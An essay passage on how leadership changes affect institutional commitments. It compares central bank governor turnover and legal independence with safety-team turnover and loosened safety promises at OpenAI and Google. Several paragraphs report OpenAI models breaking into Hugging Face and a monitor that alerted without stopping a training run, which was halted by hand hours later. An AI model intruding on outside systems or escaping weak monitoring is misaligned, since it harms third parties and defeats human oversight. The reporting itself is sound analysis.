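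Bolhuis and colleagues also report all 82 routine changes as one group, although ten of them brought in unorthodox governors. Their results therefore can't show whether an unorthodox governor would do the same damage without political interference. The governor's views may cause most of the harm, and governments that interfere may simply choose such people more often.

Political transitions are also concentrated in a few countries. Eleven of the 28 economies had none, while in four others at least three-quarters of governor changes were political. Long-term inflation expectations were close to target in countries with no political transitions, and more than two percentage points above it where nearly all transitions were political. Those countries also differ from the rest in many other ways. The difference-in-differences estimates allow for lasting differences between countries, but so few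 countries supply most of the cases that one or two unusual economies could strongly affect the results.

A last difficulty is that governments choose when to replace a governor. A president who expects a slowdown may replace the governor to get lower interest rates, but rates might have fallen somewhat under the old governor anyway. Bolhuis and colleagues found no significant difference in how inflation and interest rates moved before political and routine changes of governor. That is reassuring, but they can't account for what a government privately expected.

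Despite these doubts, the evidence is fairly strong that the reason for a change matters more than the change itself. Three separate efforts sorted exits by motive or timing because simply counting them had failed, and both studies that compared political with routine changes found the effect in the political ones. It is therefore more worrying if an AI company's owner removes a chief executive for refusing to release a model than if the same person retires on schedule. The successor's own views also matter and are often easier to find out, but they are not enough to rely on alone, because interest rates also fell under political appointees with orthodox views.

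### Does credibility belong to the person or the office?

A new governor inherits the public's trust in a central bank if people trust the institution, but may not if they trusted the previous governor personally. In *Central Bank Credibility*, Blinder (2000) calls a central bank credible if people believe it will do what it says. A former central banker himself, he sent a questionnaire to the heads of 127 central banks in 1998, and 84 replied. They rated the importance of credibility at 4.83 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifty-three economists who answered a nearly identical questionnaire gave it an average of 4.23.

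Both groups thought a good track record was among the best ways to build credibility. They gave low ratings to binding commitments and to incentive contracts of the kind Walsh proposed. *Credibility and Transparency of Central Banks*, a similar survey, found that private-sector economists also ranked a history of honesty near the top, along with a high level of independence.

A track record can belong to a person or an institution, and Blinder gives examples of both. The German Bundesbank was one of the most trusted central banks in the world even though it had missed 11 of its last 19 annual targets for money growth, because nobody doubted that it was determined to keep inflation low. In the United States in the 1980s, much of the trust in the Federal Reserve was trust in Paul Volcker himself. His successor, Alan Greenspan, became so closely identified with American policy that Senator John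 McCain joked in 1999 that he would prop Greenspan up in dark glasses and keep him in the job if he died.

These surveys record opinions, and experienced people can be wrong about credibility. Most of the central bankers agreed that a trusted central bank can bring inflation down with fewer job losses, but Blinder points out that the statistical evidence clearly contradicted this view.

Cukierman and colleagues suggest that a government might deliberately appoint a governor known for independence, then use up that reputation by pushing for easy money while the public still expects low inflation. They think this happened to Arthur Burns, who led the Federal Reserve in the 1970s.

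### Must a newcomer prove toughness?

Some economic models imply that every new governor starts with a credibility problem. In Cukierman and Meltzer's 1986 model, the public can't tell a governor who is tough on inflation from a weak one. The weak governor has a reason to imitate the tough one for a while, because surprise inflation works better once people expect low inflation. Eventually the weak governor lets inflation rise, and the public learns that the governor is weak.

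Trust in a new governor can build slowly. Suppose the public thinks a new governor is equally likely to be tough or weak. A tough governor always keeps inflation low, and a weak one has a 50% chance of doing so in any given year. After one year of low inflation, the chance that the governor is tough is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 67%. After two years it is 80%, and after three it is 89%. A single year of high inflation reduces it to zero. If weak governors always keep inflation low in their first year, the chance is still 50% after that year.

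If people judged real governors this way, the announcement of almost any newcomer would make investors more worried about inflation. The currency would tend to fall, because higher prices reduce what it can buy. Bond yields, the interest rates investors demand for lending over several years, would tend to rise.

Kuttner and Posen (2007), in *Do Markets Care Who Chairs the Central Bank?*, tested whether markets react when a central bank governor's appointment or unscheduled departure is announced, using data from 15 industrialised countries from 1974 to 2006. They compared each market's movement on the day of an announcement with its usual daily movements over the previous 90 days. They dropped one Finnish case, in which the currency moved by 13 times its usual amount, which left 49 appointments and 12 unscheduled departures. The exchange rate moved by more than about twice its usual amount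 in 11 of these 61 cases, or 18%. Chance alone would produce such a move about 5% of the time.

So investors cared who the governor was, but they did not generally treat newcomers as weak. Some currencies rose and others fell, and the average movement was close to zero. Bond yields showed the same pattern. Kuttner and Posen concluded that investors were judging each appointee individually. They found no significant reaction to the unscheduled departures, although 12 cases are too few to rule out a reaction.

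Investors can also judge a person wrongly. Australian bond yields rose by 0.15 percentage points in 1989 when the government chose Bernie Fraser as central bank governor. Critics expected Fraser, a Treasury official, to give in to political pressure, but he later introduced Australia's inflation target.

Kuttner and Posen found that announcements of a new governor were followed by unusually large exchange-rate movements less often where the central bank had a strong framework, meaning at least some independence and a public numerical goal, such as an inflation target. These movements followed 22% of announcements under weak frameworks and 11% under strong ones. Kuttner and Posen could not distinguish the 11% from chance, and no announcement under a strong framework caused an unusually large movement in bonds or shares.

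The Federal Reserve was independent but had no clear numerical goal at the time, so Kuttner and Posen classed its framework as weak. When President Reagan chose Greenspan to follow Volcker in 1987, American bond yields jumped by 0.27 percentage points, apparently because investors feared he would be soft on inflation. Volcker's reputation did not pass automatically to his successor. The difference between strong and weak frameworks remained when Kuttner and Posen left out the four American appointments, though the evidence for it was weaker. They had too few cases to separate the effect of independence from that of a numerical goal.

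### When the manner of the exit is the news

*Do Markets Care About Central Bank Governor Changes?* (Moser and Dreher, 2007) covers 20 emerging markets from 1992 to 2006. On days when a governor's early departure became public, the currency fell by more than 1% on average. It rose when governors left on schedule, although there were only nine such cases. The governor's personal background had no consistent effect.

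Moser and Dreher argue that the currency falls were not just part of a crisis that had also cost these governors their jobs, because a crisis normally unfolds over weeks or months and they measured the movement on a single day. Investors may still have been reacting to general political trouble rather than to fears about inflation. Share prices moved less clearly than currencies, and Moser and Dreher take this as a sign that inflation was the main concern, since general trouble should hurt shares just as much. That argument is plausible but not decisive, because in one of their own tests share prices also fell after early departures.

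Their explanation is that a governor's departure can change two beliefs at once: how much the next governor will dislike inflation, and how free that governor will be to act on it. They use a model in which policy is a compromise between the governor and the government. In the notation of the earlier example, inflation is:

π = λk / (1 + γε)

Here ε (epsilon) is the extra weight that the governor puts on inflation compared with the government, and γ (gamma) is the bank's independence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Inflation depends on their product, so neither lowers it if the other is zero. With λ = 1 and k = 2, a fully independent governor with ε = 3 produces inflation of 0.5. If the government forces that governor out and appoints someone with identical views, but the removal cuts the bank's independence to one half, inflation is 0.8. If independence falls to zero, inflation is 2,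 whatever the new governor believes.

On this account, an early dismissal is bad news even before anyone knows who the successor will be. This fits the fall in currencies, but is harder to reconcile with the IMF results, in which long-term expectations rose only when the successor was unorthodox. The two studies may measure different stages. On the day of a dismissal, investors know that the government has interfered but may know little about the next governor. Over the following two years, forecasters can watch what that governor does. Moser and Dreher also had only rough signs of a governor's attitude to inflation, such as whether a different party had made the appointment, so they could easily have missed an effect of personal views. An orthodox successor may be able to repair much of the damage from a political dismissal, but only through conduct that outsiders can see.

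## Do legal protections hold when a government wants a different policy?

A government that wants lower interest rates can look for a more willing central bank governor, but the law may make it wait. Since the late 1980s, many countries have changed their central bank laws to make it harder for politicians to dismiss or overrule a governor. Inflation has tended to fall in the years after these changes. But the laws work only if politicians obey them or courts enforce them, and the government can usually still choose the next governor.

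### How to score a central bank law

Economists measure a central bank's legal independence by scoring the clauses of its law. Cukierman and colleagues scored 16 clauses from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent), deliberately ignoring how each law worked in practice. Limits on lending to the government make up half of the total, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with newly created money. The rules on the governor make up 20%. Who sets policy and what objective the law gives the bank make up 15% each.

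For its legal objective, a central bank scores 1 if price stability is its main goal and it has final authority when that goal conflicts with the government's other aims. It scores 0.4 if the law lists price stability beside a goal that may conflict with it, as American law does with full employment. In the score for who sets policy, the clause that settles disputes between the bank and the government counts most.

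The rules on the governor might score as follows in an imaginary country:

| Clause | What the law provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | Six years | 0.75 |
| Appointment | The cabinet chooses the governor | 0.25 |
| Dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.83 |
| Other government jobs | Not allowed | 1.00 |

The average is about 0.71, which adds 0.14 to the bank's total. If the government changed the law to let it dismiss the governor at any time, the dismissal clause would score 0, but the total would fall by only 0.04. Replacing a loose limit on direct loans to the government with a strict one would add 0.05. So a country's overall score can rise in the same year that its governor loses all protection from dismissal. The index also doesn't cover the other members of the committee that sets interest rates, or whether their terms end at different times.

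Cukierman and colleagues warned that no law can cover every dispute, and that the gaps are left to "tradition at best" and "power politics at worst". Governments sometimes ignore clear provisions too. In 2010, Argentina's President Fernández de Kirchner broke a dismissal rule that would have scored 0.83.

### What stronger laws achieve

Cukierman and colleagues found that stronger laws protecting central bank independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) used a broader index covering 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found effects in both groups. In its estimates, moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top quarter eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and about 10.3 points in a developing one.

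Timing may explain much of this disagreement. The older data ended in 1989. In the newer data, developing countries made 12 reforms that strengthened their central banks before 1990 and 239 afterwards.

The effects also build up slowly, because part of this year's inflation carries over into next year's. Suppose a reform directly lowers inflation by one point each year, and 70% of any change carries over. Inflation falls by one point in the first year, by a total of 1.7 points by the second, and eventually by 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. If weakening a law works the same way in reverse, a government could weaken one and face little of the damage before the next election.

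Countries may reform because they have already turned against inflation, and that change of attitude could explain both the new law and the lower inflation. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque tried to address this problem by studying reforms that countries seem to have adopted under pressure from their neighbours' example. After such reforms the money supply grew more slowly relative to the economy, and inflation stayed closer to its target. The effects were largest after eight to ten years.

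This method isn't fully reliable, since whatever lowers inflation in one country may lower it across the region. The direction of the effect is also more believable than its size, because some of the estimates look too large to take literally. For example, a rise of one percentage point in the index goes with a 21% fall in excess money growth.

Jung and colleagues found clear effects in democracies and no significant ones in autocracies. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubin and Robinson had already suggested a reason for such differences. A new central bank law probably won't restrain a ruler if nothing else does. Where courts, parliament and voters already restrain a government tightly, its policies were probably not very bad, so a reform has little to improve. They therefore expected reform to help most in countries between these extremes, and their evidence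 on inflation supported this.

Governments can also change the law itself. Athanasopoulos and colleagues counted 348 reforms that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. Jung and colleagues expected the reductions to do harm, but had too few large ones to show this convincingly.

### Who gets the protected job

Politicians who lose one way of controlling a central bank may look for another, which Acemoglu and his co-authors called a "seesaw effect". One obvious way is through the choice of governor. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) covers 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. It rates how independent each person seemed at the time, using their ties to the government, international press coverage and a survey answered by 262 academic economists.

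Legal protections became much stronger over this period, but the new governors did not become more independent. Where the central bank could set monetary policy by itself, stronger legal protection for governors was associated with more political appointments. This makes sense because a government that can dismiss a governor at any time risks little by appointing an independent expert. If the governor will be in office for six years and can ignore the government's wishes, the appointment may be its only chance to influence policy. A rule against dismissal then protects the government's allies as well as its critics, and similar rules for AI companies could do the same.

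Governments made fewer political appointments of this kind when they were under international scrutiny, for example while trying to join the European Union or borrowing from the IMF. Populist governments made more of them.

Inflation was also somewhat lower under more independent governors, by about 0.46 points for each increase of one standard deviation in the rating (a typical difference between governors). Ioannidou and colleagues don't claim that the appointments caused the difference, since governments may choose allies more often when inflation is already high. The economists surveyed were also judging appointments that were sometimes decades old, and may have remembered a governor as political because inflation later rose. But investors reacted at the time, and a government's bond prices rose slightly in the days after it announced a more independent governor. They rose more in countries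 without an inflation target.

### Türkiye

The Turkish central bank was legally independent when President Erdoğan began dismissing its governors. In July 2019 he removed Murat Çetinkaya, who had resisted his calls for lower interest rates, about nine months before the end of his term. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut rates sharply and lasted 16 months. Naci Ağbal took over in November 2020 and raised rates. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after an increase of two percentage points.

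Each dismissal took effect immediately by presidential decree, and no court reinstated a governor. The lira fell steeply as investors reacted to Ağbal's removal, but the dismissal stood. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, stayed for more than two years and cut rates while inflation was rising. Erdoğan changed course only after winning re-election in May 2023, when he appointed a governor who raised rates again.

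Spreading a decision among several people gives little protection if one politician can remove them all. A committee sets interest rates in Türkiye, which should limit the effect of losing one governor, but in October 2021 Erdoğan dismissed three of the committee's members as well.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Seven governors run the US Federal Reserve. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them to staggered 14-year terms. The president can remove a governor only "for cause", which the law does not define.

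On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing agency published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. The letter alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loans. Less than 30 minutes later President Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, wrote online that she must resign. Five days later he told her she was fired. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Cook denied the accusation and sued, and by October 2026 prosecutors had not charged her.

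In September 2025 a district court ordered that Cook stay in office while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to lift that order and lost by five votes to four in June 2026 (*Trump v. Cook*, 2026). It had argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness was sufficient cause, and that a court could not keep a governor in office during the case even if the dismissal later proved unlawful. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting any of these arguments would in effect let presidents dismiss governors at will. The last argument had great practical importance, because a governor who is awarded back pay after two years has still missed two years of votes.

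Roberts wrote that judges should ask whether the alleged misconduct shows that a governor is unfit for the post, or whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise almost any past mistake could serve as a pretext, and governors would vote with that in mind. But the Court settled the case on the narrower ground that Trump had not given Cook proper notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the accusation, if true, would justify removing her.

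On the same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents can dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, even where Congress has required cause. Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that the ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent. The majority treated the Federal Reserve as an exception because the country's first national banks had also been free of presidential control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Similar legal wording now protects a governor of the Federal Reserve but not a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a difference that scoring the clauses could not have revealed.

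The White House also learned from the ruling how to try again. In October 2026 it set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the accusation and recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook. Its three members are Trump's top economic adviser and two other officials he chose. The White House later moved the hearing from 5 November to 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). In mid-November Cook refused to appear, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). In early December 2026 Cook was still a governor, more than 15 months after Trump announced he had fired her. If he dismisses her after the hearing, the courts will probably have to decide what counts as cause.

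### A new chair on an old committee

Trump could replace the Federal Reserve's chair without dismissing anyone. The chair is one of the seven governors but serves four-year terms in that role, and Jerome Powell's term as chair ended in May 2026. The Senate confirmed Trump's nominee, Kevin Warsh, by 54 votes to 45, according to This Was News' *News on May 13, 2026* (2026). Warsh promised to use his own judgement instead of following the White House.

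The handover was not entirely routine, however. Earlier in the year, the Justice Department had tried to investigate Powell over brief testimony about a building renovation. *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that a judge threw out the department's subpoenas and the case soon ended. Republican senator Thom Tillis held up the nomination of a new chair because of the investigation. Bolhuis and colleagues would probably have found this succession hard to classify, since Powell served his full term as chair but the president had openly wanted someone who would cut rates.

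A new chair of the Federal Reserve has only one of the twelve votes on American interest rates. The other six governors and five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents have the rest. Regional boards choose those presidents, subject to the governors' approval. If none of the five voting presidents agreed with the White House, the White House would need the votes of all seven governors to control interest rates. With four governors, it would control the Board of Governors, which could then refuse to approve Reserve Bank presidents it disliked. This helps explain the long court case over a single seat.

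Staggered terms make such a majority slow to build. With seven seats and 14-year terms, one term ends every two years, so a president can normally count on filling two seats in four years. Early departures speed this up. Adriana Kugler resigned in August 2025, months before her term ended, and Trump gave the seat to one of his economic advisers, Stephen Miran.

Powell, by contrast, chose to stay on the Federal Reserve's board as an ordinary governor when his successor took over as chair, which denied Trump another vacancy. Chairs usually leave at that point. The law allowed this but could not make him stay, so this protection depended on his decision.

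Democrats won control of the Senate in November 2026 and could refuse to confirm Trump's next nominees. Nick Timiraos of the Wall Street Journal thought this might be the strongest check so far and that Warsh may have to work with the board he inherited, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026).

### Did investors restrain the president?

Investors noticed the attacks on the Federal Reserve, but their reaction gave the government mixed signals. In his speech *Central bank independence*, German Bundesbank president Nagel (2026) described a study in which two of the bank's economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, measured how prices moved around the time of Trump's posts about the Federal Reserve and related press reports.

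When the pressure increased, shares and the dollar fell and gold rose, which suggests that investors were worried about American institutions. But expected inflation did not rise, and interest rates on US government bonds fell. Lower borrowing costs were part of what Trump wanted. Investors may restrain a government much less if their flight to safety makes its debt cheaper. In Türkiye, where more of the damage was to the currency, the president still waited more than two years before changing policy.

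### Ways round the law

Legal protections guard against dismissal much better than against pressure. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, pointed out in a lecture that Presidents Johnson and Nixon both pressed the Fed's leaders hard in private for lower rates. Neither president needed to remove anyone. A study that Jung and colleagues cite found that about 10% of 118 central banks faced political pressure in an average year of the 2010s, including some with strong legal independence.

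The pressure can also be personal. In Greece, prosecutors charged the wife of Yannis Stournaras, the central bank's governor, and many people saw the case as an attempt to make him resign. A court eventually found her not guilty. If a governor resigns under such pressure, there is no dismissal for a court to review. Cook refused to resign, but she has had to defend herself for more than a year, and other governors can see that they might face the same if they resist. Outsiders can't tell whether this has changed any votes.

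A government with enough support can also change or abolish the institution. President Andrew Jackson could appoint only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, and private shareholders chose the rest. In 1832 he vetoed the renewal of the bank's charter, and he easily won re-election that year. The country did not create another central bank until 1913. Congress could remove the words "for cause" from the Federal Reserve Act, as the Congressional Research Service points out, although both houses would have to pass the change and the president would normally have to sign it.

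## What happened to safety commitments when AI company leaders changed, and when they did not?

Leadership changes at AI companies provide far fewer cases than those at central banks. The best-documented attempt to replace the head of a leading AI company, at OpenAI in November 2023, failed within a week. Most of the other evidence is indirect. OpenAI has changed its heads of safety several times since then, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each dropped or loosened a published promise without changing their chief executive. These cases suggest that competition and speed weaken promises regardless of who is in charge, and that a company can lose the staff and money needed to keep a promise well before it changes the wording.

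### The attempt to replace Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired it. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned the same day. The four said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this made it hard for the board to do its job, but they did not accuse him of breaking any particular safety commitment. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites a source who blamed a difference in culture, saying that Altman and Brockman favoured selling products while Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, put the company's non-profit mission first.

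The directors had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't hold the company together afterwards. They appointed two interim chief executives in three days, first Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and then Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch. On 20 November Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. The same day, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for anyone who came, so they could threaten to leave without much fear of unemployment.

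Altman and Brockman returned on 22 November. Adam D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the new board. Altman was not initially a member but had rejoined the board by May 2024.

Lohmann's account of institutions relies on an audience that punishes a breach. OpenAI's staff and investors were the people best placed to punish a chief executive for breaking a promise, but they took the chief executive's side and punished the directors. The employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe, though many may simply have thought that the board had behaved badly, since it had explained so little. A board that wants to enforce a safety commitment against a popular leader probably has to persuade the staff first, which OpenAI's board failed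 to do with its vague complaint about candour.

A year later, OpenAI's written commitments were longer than before. It had published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after Altman's return, and the new board had set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of the committee's first members, but by September he had left and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, had become its chair. OpenAI declined to comment when the newsletter Obsolete asked why Altman had left.

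OpenAI therefore formally gained an oversight body that its chief executive didn't sit on. But any director who considers using the board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, knows what happened to the last board that tried. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. This would stop a new leader from dissolving the committee, but it would not have helped the directors in 2023, who already had all the authority they needed and lost because almost nobody would work for them.

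### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The text of OpenAI's promises survived better than the staff and money behind them. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

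Leike explained the decision publicly, writing that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ...". Goldman and Kahn (2024) put this remark at the centre of their report, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. According to Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never received the computing power it had been promised. If so, this is the clearest broken promise among these cases. The promise included a specific number, which should have made it easy to check, but nobody outside OpenAI could see how the company divided its computing power.

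If the computing power never arrived, OpenAI was already missing its target while Sutskever and Leike were still in their jobs. Leike also described a decline over several years, which would have begun before the board crisis. Their exit then looks more like a result of the broken promise than a cause of it.

The crisis may still have made things worse. Sutskever was responsible for the work that the pledge was meant to fund, and he lost his board seat when the board changed in November 2023. Fortune (2025) described Altman's removal as one of several scandals that seemed to come from disagreements inside OpenAI about safety. Superalignment plausibly had fewer powerful supporters after the crisis, but there is no public record of the team's computing budget that could show a drop.

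More people left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that he thought OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and was not ready for it. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He suspected that many of the others who had resigned shared his view, but said he couldn't speak for everyone. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

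Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised OpenAI on how the company and society could prepare for AGI, resigned in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI closed his team and moved its members elsewhere. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish, but he also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He evidently didn't think OpenAI's problems came only from the upheaval on its board, since the other companies he had in mind had not been through a similar one.

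### A safety office that keeps changing hands

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone build a weapon or hack computer systems. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the wider turnover. Of the five staff members who joined the Safety and Security Committee when it began in May 2024, only two still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI by April 2025.

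Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare uses of AI. OpenAI then put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews models against the framework. A spokesperson said the group's leaders would serve one-year terms, to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives".

With a panel, safety should depend less on one person than it does with a single head of safety. But if the panel's chair does change every year, the turnover rate is one per year, at least four times the level at which Cukierman and colleagues expected a central bank's independence to suffer seriously. The updated framework also did not list the panel's members, so outsiders would struggle to notice if a dissenting member lost their seat.

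Another former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were hard to find even inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised". When leaders change, this could matter as much as a boardroom fight, because a new head of safety can't easily keep a promise that nobody has written down in one place, and staff can't object when someone drops it.

### Safety moves into research

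In early 2026 OpenAI closed a seven-person team that promoted its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team was less than two years old. Its members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He left the company in July.

Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, announced he was leaving in the same week as Achiam. His work included the tests for dangerous capabilities. Zeff, who broke the story for WIRED, saw a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, would run safety systems under her.

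Chen's explanation was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told WIRED that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This argument is reasonable, because a safety team that works alongside developers can change how they build a model, but can do little except object if it first sees the model a week before release.

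The same OpenAI executive now answers for both research progress and safety. The risk is that conflicts between the two will be settled inside her department and never reach the board. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

By economists' standards for central banks, the choice of people looks fairly routine. Jain and Glaese both came from inside the company and from safety work, and Bolhuis and colleagues found that insiders more often take over after routine changes than after political ones. But the office itself changed. A central bank whose governor began reporting to the finance minister would lose independence even if the new governor held the same views as the old one.

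### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team about three weeks after Heidecke's exit, and it has not withdrawn the report. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) shows that the dispute is partly about a name. OpenAI still uses the team's name for the specialists who now share the work inside existing teams, but the Financial Times did not use it that way.

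In April 2025, after Candela stepped down, a spokesperson had told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work. So "disbanded" probably exaggerates how much changed in July 2026, though OpenAI's denial also plays down how far the work had already spread. Constantin was mainly concerned that no single team could now see all of a model's risks together. A model's biology and cyberattack risks might each be acceptable separately, but someone who looked at everything the model could do might still be worried.

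The change came just after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Critics thought the break-in showed that the models had reached "critical", the higher of the two thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "a plain reading" of the framework suggested they had. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but said that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review with outside advisers.

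The framework gives nobody outside the company the power to settle such a question. If the staff who know the definitions best have been scattered or replaced by new people, the company can apply the threshold more loosely without changing its wording.

### The framework's main author resigns

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models. He left in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

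Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then strengthening the safeguards, rather than the deletion of a rule. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more powerful. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations and airlines, where one person's mistake shouldn't cause a disaster. He wrote that while at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with practical experience of running such a system safely.

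In one of Robinson's examples, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, but they soon failed again. The monitoring system raised an alert but didn't shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of his essay. OpenAI has promised alerts within 30 minutes on its most capable training runs. Robinson's example suggests that a fast alert is of little use unless someone has clear instructions to act on it.

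OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had paused work on Astra in August. Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's reply can both be accurate, since a company may stop in an emergency and still be careless in its routine work.

Some readers thought that people who leave AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how much they made there. That would be useful to know, but it doesn't obviously count against Robinson, because if he still owned shares, his essay could only have made them less valuable.

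OpenAI also dismissed three safety and alignment researchers around the same time. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they broke its policy on sensitive information. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), says that Achiam, by then a former employee, accepted that safety researchers can't be free to reveal any technical secret they like, but said OpenAI needed to explain what kind of information was involved. His point is a good one because a dismissal for leaking a trade secret has little to do with safety commitments, but one for passing on evidence of a safety failure would discourage the people most likely to notice a broken promise.

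On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent a widely used way of training models on human feedback. On joining, he wrote that rapid AI progress carried a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. His appointment strengthened the committee, which can enforce OpenAI's rules, within about a month of the company losing the main author of those rules.

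### Promises that weakened under the same leader

If safety commitments only weakened after a change of leader, companies with a stable leadership would keep theirs. They don't always do so.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, almost a year and a half after Altman's return. The best-known change let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new framework also dropped a promise to test versions of OpenAI's models that the company had fine-tuned, or trained further, to be better at risky subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests give a better idea of what a determined user could get out of a model. Adler was "overall happy" to see the document updated but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

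The spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing this revision, although OpenAI published it only weeks after Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness. Someone who looked only at the dates could easily attribute the revision to the change of leader by mistake.

OpenAI's safety practices were also slipping at about the same time. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, a description the company called unfair. The day before it published the new framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It had promised at the Seoul summit to publish these reports for its frontier (most advanced) models, but said GPT-4.1 was not one of them. A company that decides which of its models count as frontier can narrow such a promise without changing the wording. OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web search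 tool, weeks before publishing the safety report in which it classified the tool as a frontier model.

Google had similar problems in 2025, while Sundar Pichai remained chief executive. In February it removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That spring it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the best models in the world, without a safety report. Fortune reported that this broke commitments Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

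Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new* (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the claim. By then, Altman had been back in charge for more than two years, and Heidecke was still head of safety systems.

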